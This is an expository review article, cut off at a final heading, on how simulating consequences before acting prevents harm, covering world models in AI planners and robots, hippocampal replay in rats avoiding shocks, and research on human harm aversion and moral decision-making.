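# Simulating consequences before acting: how it prevents harm, and what human forecasting errors predict about AI

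## What it means to simulate an action before taking it

Simulating an action before taking it means working out, in a mind or a computer model, what the action would lead to while there is still time to do something else. People do this many times a day. Some other animals seem to do it too, such as rats that recall the path to a place where they once received a shock and then turn back. Engineers now build the same procedure into robots and software agents. Simulation can prevent harm because a mistake in a simulation injures nobody. It can also fail, since a simulation may leave out an accident that the action would cause, or predict one that it wouldn't.

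### Terms and two examples

*Prospection* is psychologists' term for imagining possible futures and judging how good or bad they would be. According to Gilbert and Wilson (2007), in *Prospection*, all animals can predict the pleasure or pain of events they have experienced before, but humans can also predict it for events they have never experienced, by simulating them. *Simulation*, a narrower term, means stepping through the likely consequences of an action without taking it.

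Take a driver who is running late and reaches an intersection. A left turn leads to Cedar Street and would save her a minute. She also knows that the school on Cedar Street has just let out, pictures a child stepping out between two parked cars, and drives straight on. Two pieces of knowledge went into that decision. The psychology paper *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, which explains the idea with the same left turn, separates them into a transition function (where each action leads, and with what probability) and a reward function (how desirable each result is). In the simplest case the two combine like this:

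value of an action = sum over its outcomes of (probability of the outcome × how good or bad it is)

Choosing in this way, by simulating consequences, is *model-based* choice.

A second driver turns left at the same corner because turning left has usually got him there sooner. His choice is *model-free*: it rests on a stored value, and he works out no consequences at the moment of choosing. In a common form of such learning, the stored value Q of an action moves a little way toward the latest result after every trial:

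Q ← Q + β(r + γV − Q)

Here r is the reward just received, V the stored value of the situation that the action led to, β the size of the adjustment and γ a discount on later rewards. This update reduces the whole history to one number and keeps no record of what produced it. *Models of morality*, a review of the neuroscience, describes the model-free system as retrospective for this reason. If the school opened last week, the second driver learned that number when there were no children on the street, and only new experience there will change it. The first driver can adjust after simply hearing about the school. But habits take little effort, and as *Making better decisions in groups* points out, they work well for someone with long experience in a world that stays the same.

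A machine that chooses by simulation needs a *world model*, a learned model that predicts what the environment will do next, given the current situation and an action. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) does not count a system as a world model merely because it generates plausible video of the future. A planner could do little with such a system, because planning requires predicting how the outcome changes with the action.

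*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of world models trained on about 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. A fixed network first converts each camera image into a grid of numbers. The world model takes those numbers, the position of the arm and a proposed movement, and predicts the numbers for the next image. Feeding each prediction back in with the next movement produces a *rollout*, which is one imagined sequence of actions and consequences. An operator sets a task with one photograph of the finished state, such as an object held in the air. A search program then proposes many sequences of movements, rolls each one out, keeps those whose last predicted image is closest to the photograph, and proposes new sequences that resemble them. The arm carries out the beginning of the best plan, and the search starts again from the new camera image. Using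 the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters, a real arm grasped the object in 67% of trials and lifted it in 50%.

### History

Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, compared thought to the scale models that engineers test before they build a bridge or a ship. An organism with a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives and "react to future situations before they arise". Craik thought a more limited version of this ability leads animals to avoid danger instead of going through "repeated bitter experience". Five years later, the psychologist Edward Tolman argued that rats learn a "cognitive map" of a maze as well as a chain of rewarded turns. The review *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* treats model-based learning as a formal version of that map. Around 1990, Sutton, in *Integrated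 Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, tested Dyna, a program that learns a model of its surroundings and practices on the model between real moves. In a small maze, a version without imagined moves learned one more step of the route on each trip, while a version with 100 imagined moves for every real one usually had the best route by its fourth trip. Dyna kept its knowledge in tables, which suit only small worlds. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, instead used neural networks that learned from the pixels of video games, and they trained a game-playing agent entirely inside the learned model before moving it to the real game. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls theirs the first paper to make this work at scale on pixels.

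### Four steps from forecast to avoided harm

A simulation prevents harm only if the agent does four things. It has to generate a future that would really follow from the action, and consider enough possible futures to include the harmful one. It then has to judge that outcome bad enough to avoid, and change its action because of the forecast.

Generation fails when the model is wrong about the world. Craik expected any working model to fail somewhere because it differs from the thing it imitates, and so "is bound somewhere to break down". In RoboJEPA, errors often start where the gripper touches an object. Smaller models blur these contacts in their predictions, and those with fewer than 2 billion parameters often had the arm open its gripper after a good grasp and drop the object. Errors also accumulate over a rollout because each prediction is the input to the next. Zholus and colleagues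 first trained their models to predict only two steps ahead from their own output. On a simulated task that required reaching around a kitchen appliance, a model with 300 million parameters then did better than one with a billion. After they extended this training to ten steps, performance improved consistently with model size. They sharpened the images at the same time, so the longer rollouts may not fully explain the change.

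Planning makes a wrong model more dangerous, because a search for the action with the best forecast also finds actions whose forecasts are good only because the model is wrong. Ha and Schmidhuber saw this in a game where monsters throw fireballs. Their agent found a way of moving that put out the fireballs as they formed in the learned model, but no such move exists in the real game.

A simulation can leave out important outcomes even when each future it generates is realistic. Ha and Schmidhuber's model of a video game produces a range of possible next frames, and a setting called the temperature controls how widely the program samples from that range. At the lowest temperature they tried, each moment in which a monster held its fire was realistic, but the monsters never fired at all. An agent trained at that setting survived an average of 2,086 out of a possible 2,100 time steps in the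 model, but only 193 in the real game, where an agent moving at random lasted 210. At a higher temperature, which made the learned game less predictable than the real one, the agent lasted 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game.

RoboJEPA is more limited because it is deterministic and predicts only one future for a given sequence of movements. Zholus and colleagues trained it to minimize absolute error. The median is the guess that minimizes average absolute error, and an accident that happens 2% of the time barely changes the median.

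Time also limits how many action sequences can be simulated. With four possible moves at each step, ten moves can be sequenced in more than a million ways. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2-AC, a forerunner of RoboJEPA, takes about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about 4 minutes for planning with full video under comparable conditions. People and machines therefore stop early and consider only some of the possible sequences.

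Valuation fails when the simulation includes a harmful outcome but gives it too little weight. RoboJEPA scores a plan solely by the distance between its last predicted image and the photograph of the goal. If the arm would bump a bystander's hand on the way, but the hand would be gone by the last image, the collision does not worsen the plan's score. People instead judge a future event by how imagining it makes them feel. In a 2009 essay, which the blog post *How the brain talks to itself* (2009) summarizes, Gilbert and Wilson described how a person previews an event and takes their reaction to the preview as a forecast of how the event itself will feel. But that reaction also depends on present circumstances. Imagining chocolate cake pleases a hungry person more than a full one, regardless of how hungry that person will be when the cake arrives.

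The last step fails when the agent makes a sound forecast and then ignores it. In the brain, model-based valuation competes with stored habits and with a Pavlovian system that, as *Models of morality* describes, promotes automatic approach and withdrawal. A driver can picture the child on Cedar Street and find that she has already turned the wheel. In a machine, the designer decides how much the forecast affects the action. RoboJEPA's arm moves only as the search directs, so the forecast always affects what it does. A program that logs a warning and proceeds anyway gets no benefit from the first three steps.

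### A shortcut with a 2% chance of damage

An agent with a perfect model of an action can still choose wrongly if it samples too few futures to include rare accidents. Suppose a shortcut saves 1 unit but has a 2% chance of causing 100 units of damage. The expected damage is 0.02 × 100 = 2, twice the saving, so the agent should decline. If it samples 20 futures from its model and averages them, the probability that none includes an accident is 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67. About two times in three, then, the agent estimates a gain of 1 and takes the shortcut. Otherwise it sees at least one accident, estimates the damage at 5 or more, and declines.

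Across many such agents, the average damage estimate is exactly right at 2, since two thirds of them estimate 0 and the rest about 6. Most of them still make the wrong choice. Sampling more futures helps, but slowly, and an agent that samples 99 still misses the accident about one time in seven.

No amount of sampling will reveal the accident in two variants of the example. In the first, the damage comes at the tenth step but every rollout ends at the fifth. In the second, the agent learned its model from 50 real trips. The probability that none of those trips included an accident is 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36, and in that case a model that only reproduces them will never generate one. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) likewise warns in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* that safety-critical failures and rare faults may never appear in a fixed body of training data.

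### Structural and motivational errors

The shortcut mistakes are *structural* errors. They occur because every simulator draws on limited experience and has to stop simulating at some point, so they should appear in learned models as well as in people. *Motivational* errors come from human feelings or motives, as when someone expects a plan to succeed because they have already promised the result. A learned model should show these only if its training passes them on, for instance through text that people wrote or through rewards for forecasts that please people.

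Gilbert and Wilson list several sources of error in emotional forecasts, including some of each kind. People tend to imagine events using unrepresentative memories and to omit incidental details that will matter. A robot's world model with little data could make both errors, but hunger could not affect how it imagines a cake, because the robot has no hunger. People's tendency to dwell on the first moments of an imagined event is harder to classify. Perhaps they stop imagining early, or perhaps feelings are strongest then. Impact bias, the tendency to overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect one's feelings, may well have sources of both kinds.

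Even a very simple program can make a structural error. Sutton let three versions of Dyna learn a long route through a maze and then, after 3,000 steps, opened a shortcut. Two of the three never found it during the test. A person might keep to an old route out of fondness or fear of getting lost, but these programs did so only because their knowledge dated from before the change and nothing in their design made them check it again. The third version received a bonus for actions it had not tried in a long time, and it found the shortcut.

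The test's results are easier to interpret for some systems than for others. A language model learns from human writing, so when it repeats a human error, it may have learned the error from the text or made it independently because of limits on what it can predict. A robot world model allows a cleaner comparison because it learns from images and movements, although people operated many of the robots by remote control and chose what to record. The absence of an error is also hard to interpret, because a model with far more experience than any person, or with longer rollouts, may avoid a structural error that a smaller model would make.

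## Rats that recall the path to a shock and turn back

A robot's designers can read every rollout its planner produces, but researchers have to infer from electrode recordings that a rat is simulating a danger. The best-known evidence comes from rats that stop partway along a track, short of a place where they once received a shock. While they stand there, cells in their brains fire in the same order as they would if the rats walked on to that place. The rats then turn back, though it is harder to establish that the firing makes them do so.

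### Decoding a path the rat is not walking

The hippocampus is a structure deep in the brain that both people and rats need in order to form new memories of places. Many of its neurons are *place cells*. Each one fires mainly when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings, the cell's *place field*. Researchers let a rat walk around while they record how often each cell fires at each position. They can then run the inference backward and estimate a position from the firing alone, using Bayes' rule:

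P(position | spikes) ∝ P(spikes | position) × P(position)

Suppose a cell fires 20 times a second when the rat is at the far end of a track and once every two seconds elsewhere. If spikes come at random at those rates, a single spike within 20 milliseconds is about 27 times as likely when the rat is at the far end. Dozens of cells give a much more precise estimate of position. *The content of hippocampal "replay"* (Pfeiffer, 2018) shows an example with 91 cells on a 1.8-meter track, decoded in 20-millisecond windows that advance 5 milliseconds at a time. The estimate follows the rat's real position while it runs, but during a pause it can move away from the rat and cross the track in a fraction of a second.

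Neuroscientists call these sequences *replay*, and most occur during ripples, which are bursts of fast oscillation that last 50 to 100 milliseconds and appear when the animal sleeps, eats, grooms or stands quietly. Replay can run forward or backward along a path. A moving or alert rat instead shows a slower rhythm called theta, with 6 to 10 cycles a second. In each theta cycle, the place cells represent where the rat is and then places ahead of it, a sequence called a *forward sweep*. In a 2007 experiment by Johnson and Redish, the sweeps ran down the alternative routes when rats stood at the maze junction where a wrong turn had the worst consequences.

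Replay is flexible. Pfeiffer reports that it can appear after a single run along a new track, and that a rat pausing in one enclosure can replay a path through another. Other rats have replayed shortcuts they never took. But a decoded path is always an estimate, and there is no independent record of what the rat's brain was representing. The methods paper *Evaluating hippocampal replay without a ground truth* therefore recommends comparing conditions both by how many replays a method detects and by how strongly those replays favor one track over another.

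### Why rats look both ways, and why they stop

A rat at a junction often turns its head from one path to the other before setting off. Psychologists call this *vicarious trial and error* because the rat seems to be trying each path without walking it. Tolman, who proposed the cognitive map, found that rats did it more while learning to tell a black curtain from a white one, and less once they had learned.

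Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues (2016), in *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error*, explain the decline by what looking ahead is worth. The simulated rat in their computer model chooses among whole plans, such as "go right" or "look ahead, then go right", and scores each one:

value of a plan = expected reward + expected gain in information

A rat that looks ahead retrieves memories of earlier trials. This delays its reaching the food but can help it determine which arm of the maze holds the food. The simulated rat looked ahead in its first trials and stopped once it was confident of the location, because looking again would have added almost no information. When the food moved, it began looking ahead again. The model shows that a sensible animal would shift from simulation to model-free choice in this way, but not that a rat's brain calculates the delay and the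 value of the information. A rat that has stopped looking ahead, like the driver who turns left out of habit, gets no warning of harm.

People do something similar. In *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation* (Huynh, Alstatt and colleagues, 2021), volunteers moved around a virtual track whose corners offered a short video or some candy after a delay. They were more likely to pause, or to turn one way and then the other, when the delay was close to the longest they would usually accept.

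### Pausing with a damaged hippocampus

If the pause reflects a forward sweep, damage to the hippocampus should reduce pausing. Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012), in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, trained rats on a maze that forks twice and ends in four boxes, only one of which gave access to chocolate cereal. After a rat found the cereal, the researchers kept it in that box for nine more trials before moving it to another. After this training, six rats received injections of a toxin that destroyed an average of 60% of the cell layers of the hippocampus. Five others had a sham operation that left the hippocampus intact. In the later tests, the rats had to jump a 14-centimeter gap to reach a box, so wrong choices took more effort.

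Over 16 sessions, the rats with damage chose correctly less often than the intact rats (p < 0.007). They made more errors both while searching for the food and after they had found it. Yet overall they looked back and forth about as much as the intact rats (p = 0.88). Intact rats looked more before they had found the food than afterward (p < 0.05), while rats with damage showed no significant difference (p ≈ 0.14) and seemed to run down the first alley they came to. Bett and colleagues tested each group separately, so a significant result in the five intact rats and a nonsignificant one in the six with damage do not show that the groups differ in when they looked.

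The same rats then learned to choose between two doorways, one with a black curtain and one with a white one. Hippocampal damage did not significantly affect their accuracy (p = 0.36) or how much they looked back and forth (p = 0.72). Rats with and without the damage looked back and forth a lot at first but little by the eighth session. Later the researchers opened a third doorway, with a gray curtain and no food behind it. The rats then looked back and forth more and made more mistakes, although the color that led to food had not changed.

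A rat can pause and look without an intact hippocampus, so a pause alone is poor evidence that it is mentally running through a path. The contrast between the two tasks could also be due to timing, because the rats learned the maze before surgery and the curtains after it, when other brain regions could have taken over the learning. Neither task involved much danger. A rat that chose wrongly in the maze was confined for ten seconds.

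### The shocks at the dark end of the track

Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Hippocampal awake replay in fear memory retrieval*, recorded place cells in rats trained to fear part of a track. Bono, Zannone and colleagues (2023) summarize the procedure in *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays*. On the first day, the rats explored a straight track, half of it dark and half brightly lit. The second day had four trials with rests between them. In the first trial, the rats again moved freely and strongly preferred the dark half. In the second, they started in the light half and received two mild foot shocks when they entered a shock zone in the dark half.

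In the third trial, the rats started in the light and could move freely. They never entered the shock zone, mostly avoided the dark half they had preferred before, and spent much of their time near the middle of the track. When they reached the boundary between light and dark, their place cells replayed the path from where they stood to the shock zone. In the fourth trial, the researchers placed them in the shock zone and let them explore from there.

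The replay ran forward from the rat's position to the place it was avoiding. The human study *Model-based aversive learning in humans is supported by preferential task state reactivation* treats this as a possible neural signature of harm avoidance, in which the animal simulates the path, reaches the shock in the simulation and stays where it is. The sequence of events fits that account, but it also fits accounts in which the rat forecasts nothing at that moment.

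### Explanations other than simulation

Wu and colleagues describe the replay as memory retrieval. The rat may just remember the shock and be afraid, without working out that walking on would lead to another one. Signs of recollection precede avoidance in mice. In *Control of recollection by slow gamma dominating mid-frequency gamma in hippocampus CA1*, mice stood still while the apparatus carried them toward a shock zone, then ran away from it. Just before they ran, a slower rhythm in the hippocampus dominated a faster one, a pattern the researchers link to recollection.

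However, the rat could be both retrieving a memory and simulating. If it recalls the route to the shock in the order it would walk it, the memory includes the consequence of walking on, so the rat could be using its memory as a world model. If a rat replayed a dangerous route it had never walked, retrieval alone could not explain it, but Wu's rats had already explored the whole track.

A more deflationary explanation is that replay goes wherever experience and the layout of the track lead it. Diekmann and colleagues (2023), in *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure facilitates spatial learning*, built a program that stores each move it makes and picks the next move to replay at random, favoring those with a high priority:

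priority = strength × similarity × (1 − inhibition)

No term in the formula detects danger. Strength grows with how often the program has made the move or received a reward for it. Similarity reflects how close the move is to the one just replayed, taking walls into account. Inhibition stops the program from repeatedly replaying the same spot, so the sequence moves on.

The researchers gave the program a track of 20 positions, with a shock zone covering the last two positions of the dark half. The program ran 30 laps, and the researchers weighted its memories by the time that real rats had spent in the dark and in the light. It then received one shock. When it later stopped in front of the dark half, its replays mostly entered the dark and reached the shock zone, because most of its experience was there. So a replay that leads into danger does not by itself show that an animal is checking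 for danger. The researchers did not try to reproduce exactly where and how often Wu's rats replayed, so fear may also have affected the pattern.

In the same model, replay taught avoidance. After five further trials the program had learned to move away from the shock from positions in the dark half, and over the next five this preference spread into the light. Replay may thus protect an animal by changing what it has stored, with no forecast at the moment of choice. Bono and colleagues reached a similar result with a simulated network of neurons. Their network learns how often it can expect to visit each place from its present position, counting later visits for less. The value of a position follows from those expectations:

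value of a position = sum over places of (expected visits × reward or punishment there)

An agent without replay kept exploring the dark half of the track after its shock. A second agent, which replayed the path to the shock zone each time it reached the middle of the track, mostly stayed out of the dark half. Doubling the number of learning updates did not help the agent without replay, so the second agent's advantage came from the path it replayed. Bono and colleagues add that an animal planning with a model could produce the same data.

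If the rat uses replay to decide, interrupting replay at the boundary should change what the rat does next. If replay instead trains stored values, the interruption should mainly affect later visits. Evidence from rats seeking food is mixed. According to the review *The hippocampus as a generative model* (2026), replay predicted where rats in an open arena would go next. But a study that compared replay with past and future choices found no link to the next choice. Those rats tended to replay places where they had found rewards earlier and places they had not visited recently. In *Long‐Term Memory Updating Parallels Altered Awake and Sleep Hippocampal Replays* (2025), replay while rats ate at the start of the maze predicted their choices around the time they began to revise an old preference. Replay did not predict choices on a day when four of the rats had encountered the new rewards but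 had not yet begun to revise their preference.

*A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* compares replay to the rollouts of an artificial agent to argue that replay is used for planning. Both follow paths the animal or agent could take next, and both happen while it stands still. Olafsdottir and colleagues suggest that replay switches between maintaining memories and guiding decisions, depending on the task and on how alert the animal is. That is plausible, but it makes the replay at the edge of the dark half harder to interpret, since a rat that has just learned to fear the track has reason both to maintain that memory and to plan its next move.

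### A robot that guards the food

A newer experiment, reported by Calvin, Erickson and colleagues (2025) in *Dorsal hippocampus represents locations to avoid as well as locations to approach*, deals with some of these difficulties. Six rats ran between food in a nest and food at the far end of a track, past a robot with pincers and a tail. On four days, after the first 15 laps, the robot had a one-in-five chance on each lap of attacking by screeching and surging forward when the rat crossed an unmarked line.

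After the attacks began, the rats turned around more often on the way out than they had on days without the robot (p = 0.001), but not on the way home, when the robot never attacked. In the half second before a retreat, their place cells represented the robot and the attack line more than on other trips through the same position in the same direction, so the layout of the track alone can't explain the difference. Unlike the signal Wu and colleagues found, this one came in forward sweeps during theta, without ripples.

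Ripples did occur while the rats hesitated in the nest. After the first attack, bursts of activity in the nest seemed to represent the robot more often. Calvin and colleagues decoded the same bursts twice, once with place fields measured before the attack and once with fields measured after it. The increase appeared only with the later fields, which showed it even in bursts from before the attack. The attack had changed what the cells represented, rather than which cells the rats activated. Some cells had gained new place fields at the robot's location, which was not where the rat had been when the robot attacked. An apparent increase in how often a rat thinks about a danger can therefore be partly due to a lasting change in its map.

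### Interfering with the hippocampus

All of this evidence is correlational, and only interfering with the brain can show whether replay causes avoidance. Pfeiffer cites six studies in which disrupting ripples impaired memory. In a recent example, *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema* (2026), a computer detected each ripple as it began in four resting or sleeping rats and triggered a brief electrical pulse to break it up. This impaired the rats' usually rapid learning of new associations. The result is good evidence that ripples contribute to learning, but the pulses came after the experience, not during a decision about danger.

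Other studies of avoidance have used less precise interventions. In *An alternative inhibitory avoidance task for studying hippocampus-dependent spatial aversive memory* (2026), mice learned to give up a short path to a reward because it exposed them to puffs of air. When the researchers suppressed activity in the hippocampus, the mice were worse at retrieving that memory six hours later. Suppression silences replay, sweeps and ordinary place coding together, so we can't tell from this result which of them the mice needed. The studies reviewed in *Hippocampal damage disrupts the latent decision-making processes underlying approach-avoidance conflict processing* (2025) have the same problem. Rats with damage to the lower (ventral) hippocampus more readily approach things associated with both reward and punishment, and monkeys with hippocampal damage more readily fetch food placed near a potential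 predator.

Calvin and colleagues also gave the anti-anxiety drug diazepam to five other rats, and it reduced both their anxious behavior and their ripples. Perhaps the rats worried less because they imagined the robot less, but diazepam acts throughout the brain and could have reduced each independently. None of these experiments directly tested whether replay makes a rat turn back, which would require detecting a replay heading for the shock zone, stopping it while the rat is still at the boundary, and seeing whether the rat walks on.

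### The same path can lead to food

Even if such an experiment succeeded and the rat walked on, the replayed path would be only part of the explanation, because rats produce similar sequences before they run *toward* something. The rat took the path its place cells traced in the open arena but refused to take the one they traced at the edge of the dark half, so something other than the sequence has to distinguish the two cases.

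The value formula of Bono and colleagues explicitly separates the forecast from the reward. If a rat in the middle of the track has an expected-visit score of 0.6 for the far end, food worth 1 there adds 0.6 to the value of the rat's position, while a shock worth −1 subtracts 0.6. The forecast is the same in both cases. Pezzulo and colleagues note that researchers have recorded signs of expected reward in real rats as they look ahead at a junction. These signs appear in the ventral striatum, which receives input from the hippocampus. Calvin's rats may have weighed one outcome against the other in this way. When they paused on the track, their place cells represented both the robot and the food beyond it. The food was less prominent before a retreat, and Calvin and colleagues suggest that this difference may distinguish going on from turning back.

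The rats in Wu's experiment had learned that the place was dangerous from two shocks they received there, so they were avoiding a harm they had already suffered. Past harm also mattered in Calvin's experiment. For two days the robot stood still beside the track, and the rats did not turn around significantly more often than when it was absent. They became cautious after it attacked. This gives no sign that the rats anticipated a new harm, but it does not prove that rats cannot, because an unfamiliar machine may not look dangerous to them.

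Rats can go somewhat beyond their own experience. In one experiment that Diekmann and colleagues modeled, rats saw food in an arm of a maze that they could not enter, and their place cells traced a path through that arm before they had ever entered it. A rat that had neither felt a shock nor perceived any sign of one would have nothing bad to replay, much like a robot's world model trained on recordings without failures. Wu's rats had already been shocked twice, so replay could spare them only a third shock, the kind of repeated harm that Craik had in mind.

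## What holds people back from harm: imagined consequences or aversion to the act

The rats at the edge of the dark half were avoiding harm to themselves, but people also hold back from harming others. Someone about to hit another person may stop because they imagine the injury, or because hitting feels wrong in itself, whatever they expect to follow. These reasons are hard to tell apart in everyday life because acts that feel violent usually injure somebody. Psychologists have therefore studied acts that feel violent but injure nobody, and patients who have trouble imagining consequences or acting on them.

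### Pretend violence

In *Simulating Murder* (2012), Cushman, Gray and colleagues asked volunteers to carry out five pretend acts of violence. They hit a research assistant's shin with a hammer (he wore a plastic pipe under a fake trouser leg), smashed a rubber hand with a rock, fired a metal replica of a handgun at his face, drew a rubber knife across his throat, and smacked a realistic baby doll against a table. Before each act, the experimenter stressed that it would hurt no one, then left the volunteer alone for a minute to hold the hammer or gun and think about using it.

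The 108 volunteers formed three groups. One group performed the acts, and another watched an experimenter perform them. The third group made similar movements with no violent meaning, such as hammering an imaginary nail or cutting a cardboard loaf with the rubber knife. The researchers measured how strongly each person's blood vessels resisted the flow of blood, which increases when the vessels narrow under stress:

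resistance = (mean arterial pressure ÷ cardiac output) × 80

The average changes from the resting level were:

| Group | Before the act | After the act |
|---|---|---|
| Performed pretend violence | +75 | +47 |
| Watched pretend violence | +34 | +10 |
| Performed harmless movements | +29 | −28 |

Overall, resistance rose more in those who performed the violence than in those who watched it (p < 0.05) or made harmless movements (p < 0.01). Before the act, the gap between performing and watching was a little over half a standard deviation, and it was already present in the first minute of thinking.

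The comparison with watching suggests that people were averse to the act itself. If their blood vessels had narrowed because they imagined the assistant in pain, watching should have narrowed them just as much, since he would suffer the same injury either way. But the watchers' vessels reacted less, even though they later reported feeling about as bad as the performers did.

However, a volunteer might react more strongly to imagining the assistant bleeding if she had caused the injury than if someone else had, and that would still be a reaction to an imagined outcome. Cushman and colleagues conclude only that concern for the victim is unlikely to be the sole cause of the reaction. They also excluded 33 volunteers from the physiological analysis, mostly because of faulty equipment, errors or implausible readings.

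Only one volunteer refused all five acts, so most people's aversion was too weak to stop them from doing something they knew to be harmless. In *Action, Outcome, and Value*, Cushman (2013) accepts that the expected outcome presumably decided whether the volunteers pulled the trigger, and hopes that they would not have shot the experimenter if the gun had been real.

Some evidence links the bodily reaction to moral judgment. In a companion study, Cushman and colleagues measured the same reaction while people did stressful mental arithmetic, then asked them how acceptable it would be to throw one person off a sinking lifeboat to save the rest. People with stronger reactions found it less acceptable (r = −0.31, 51 people), a correlation that accounts for about a tenth of the variation in answers. The relationship disappeared when the question required a yes or no.

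Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) tried to separate concern for the victim from aversion to the act by asking people directly. Cushman summarizes work by the same three researchers in which people rated how upset they would be to stab a fellow actor with a stage knife, and how upset they would be to see a football player break his leg. Discomfort with the stage knife strongly predicted who would reject sacrificing one person to save several, even when the questions were asked two years apart, while discomfort with the broken leg predicted it weakly or not at all.

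### Patients who know the risk and take it

Imagining the consequences of an act can restrain someone only if what they imagine affects their choice. In some patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes, it seems not to. One of them, known as E.V.R., solved social and ethical problems in the laboratory as well as healthy people did, but repeatedly made decisions in his own life that hurt him.

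To measure this problem, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues devised the card game now called the Iowa gambling task, described in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (1994). A player receives $2,000 in play money and draws 100 cards from four decks. In two of the decks, each card pays $100, but every ten cards also bring penalties totaling $1,250, for a net loss of $250. In the other two, each card pays $50 and every ten cards bring penalties totaling $250, for a net gain of $250. Players do not know the payoffs or penalties in advance.

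The 44 healthy volunteers tried all the decks and gradually moved to the $50 ones. E.V.R. and six similar patients kept going back to the $100 decks. Nine patients with damage elsewhere in the brain played about as well as the healthy volunteers. E.V.R. took the test three more times over the following months and did no better.

Bechara and colleagues concluded that the patients were insensitive to future consequences, whether good or bad. An excessive attraction to rewards could also explain the result, so they tried a version of the task with immediate penalties and delayed rewards. The immediate penalties influenced the patients more than the later rewards did. Other research suggested that such patients could imagine future outcomes as well as anyone. The researchers therefore proposed that the patients lacked a *somatic marker*, a bodily feeling that marks an imagined outcome as good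 or bad. On this account, the patients can forecast an outcome but cannot properly value it. *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996) similarly says that the patients may realize what their actions will lead to and still not act accordingly.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, pointed out that the game does not separate present from future consequences, because any penalty comes with the card that causes it. The next card is worth an average of 100 − 125 = −$25 from a bad deck and 50 − 25 = +$25 from a good one, so a player who cared only about that card should still choose the good decks.

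They suggested instead that the patients had trouble giving up a choice that used to pay. The $100 decks look better at first, and one of them gives nine wins in a row before a loss of $1,250. When the neuroscientists Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards to remove this early advantage, patients with the same kind of damage did about as well as healthy players.

Maia and McClelland also questioned whether healthy players need a bodily feeling to guide them. Bechara's group had earlier found that players began to choose well before they could explain why. When Maia and McClelland asked 20 students more detailed questions, the students could identify the best decks more reliably than they chose them. It is also unclear whether the measured feeling is a warning. Healthy players sweat slightly more before drawing from a bad deck, but in a version where the good decks had the more variable payoffs,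 they sweated more before drawing from the good decks.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* that their theory was about emotion and did not depend on whether players' knowledge was conscious. Several patients had worked out which decks were bad and kept choosing them, without the extra sweating seen in healthy players. Bechara and colleagues added that people may need an emotional signal to give up a rewarding choice. Maia and McClelland (2005) answered that patients without such signals should then have done badly with the rearranged decks too. They thought that no evidence required the somatic marker theory, though they did not think it had been disproved.

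The result with the rearranged decks is a serious problem for the original claim, because the patients chose normally from those decks even though the gains and losses were the same. But both sides agree that some patients can report which decks are bad and still choose them, so knowing about a bad outcome is not always enough to prevent it. Players in the game lost their own play money, so the task is only indirect evidence about harm to others.

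### Patients who have trouble picturing what will happen

McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, studied how people with the opposite difficulty make decisions about harming others. Five men with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain were less able to visualize a scenario and its consequences. They and 11 healthy men answered 50 written dilemmas. In the hardest dilemmas, killing one person would save several. For example, a submarine captain could shoot a dying crew member so that the others would have enough oxygen to reach the surface.

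The patients were less willing to kill than the healthy men were. They should have been more willing if people refuse to kill mainly because they picture the victim's suffering. The patients' skin conductance showed stronger emotional arousal, and they said they had decided by emotional instinct. By contrast, patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage agree to kill more often than healthy people do in such dilemmas.

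It seems, then, that people can refuse to kill without simulating the result in detail. But these dilemmas are unusual because the imagined consequences favor the killing. The patients' poor visualization may have weakened their image of the rescued crew more than their image of the man with the bullet wound. If all the consequences had been reasons not to do harm, the same patients might have been less restrained than other people. The sample was also very small, and nobody had to act on their answer.

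Concern for victims seems to matter. *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy* (2025), a study of dementia patients, found that those less averse to harming others tended to have less empathic concern and poorer perspective taking (p = 0.02 for each). Harm aversion was not significantly related to executive function, the abilities used in planning and self-control (p = 0.39).

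This fits the idea that imagining a victim's suffering holds people back, but it also fits the psychologist R. J. R. Blair's theory of how aversion to an act develops. In his theory, a child hits another child, who cries, and the first child finds the crying unpleasant. After enough repetitions, the first child finds hitting unpleasant even when nobody cries. Someone who isn't bothered by others' distress would then lack both kinds of restraint, so we can't use a correlation with empathy to determine which kind is at work.

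### Imagining a good deed

Experiments on helping offer more direct evidence that imagining an event can change how people intend to treat others. Gaesser and Schacter (2014), in *Episodic simulation and episodic memory can increase intentions to help others*, found that people were more willing to help a person in need after imagining a specific scene of themselves helping, or remembering a time they had helped in a similar way. The more vividly they imagined the scene, the more willing they were.

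Gaesser, Keeler and Young (2018) report the effect across a series of studies. To test whether any thought about helping has the same result, Gaesser, Hirschfeld-Kroen and colleagues (2019), in *A role for the medial temporal lobe subsystem in guiding prosociality*, included comparison conditions in which people read the same kind of story or thought about helping without picturing a particular event. Activity in a brain network that includes the hippocampus predicted how much the conditions changed people's intentions.

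These replications come from an overlapping group of researchers, and they measured what people said they would do. They also don't establish why imagining the scene makes people more willing to help. Participants pictured themselves helping, which may have made helping seem like something they would plausibly do, without making them think further about how the other person would benefit. Being more willing to help a stranger also doesn't necessarily make someone less likely to hurt one.

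### Two ways to value a harmful act

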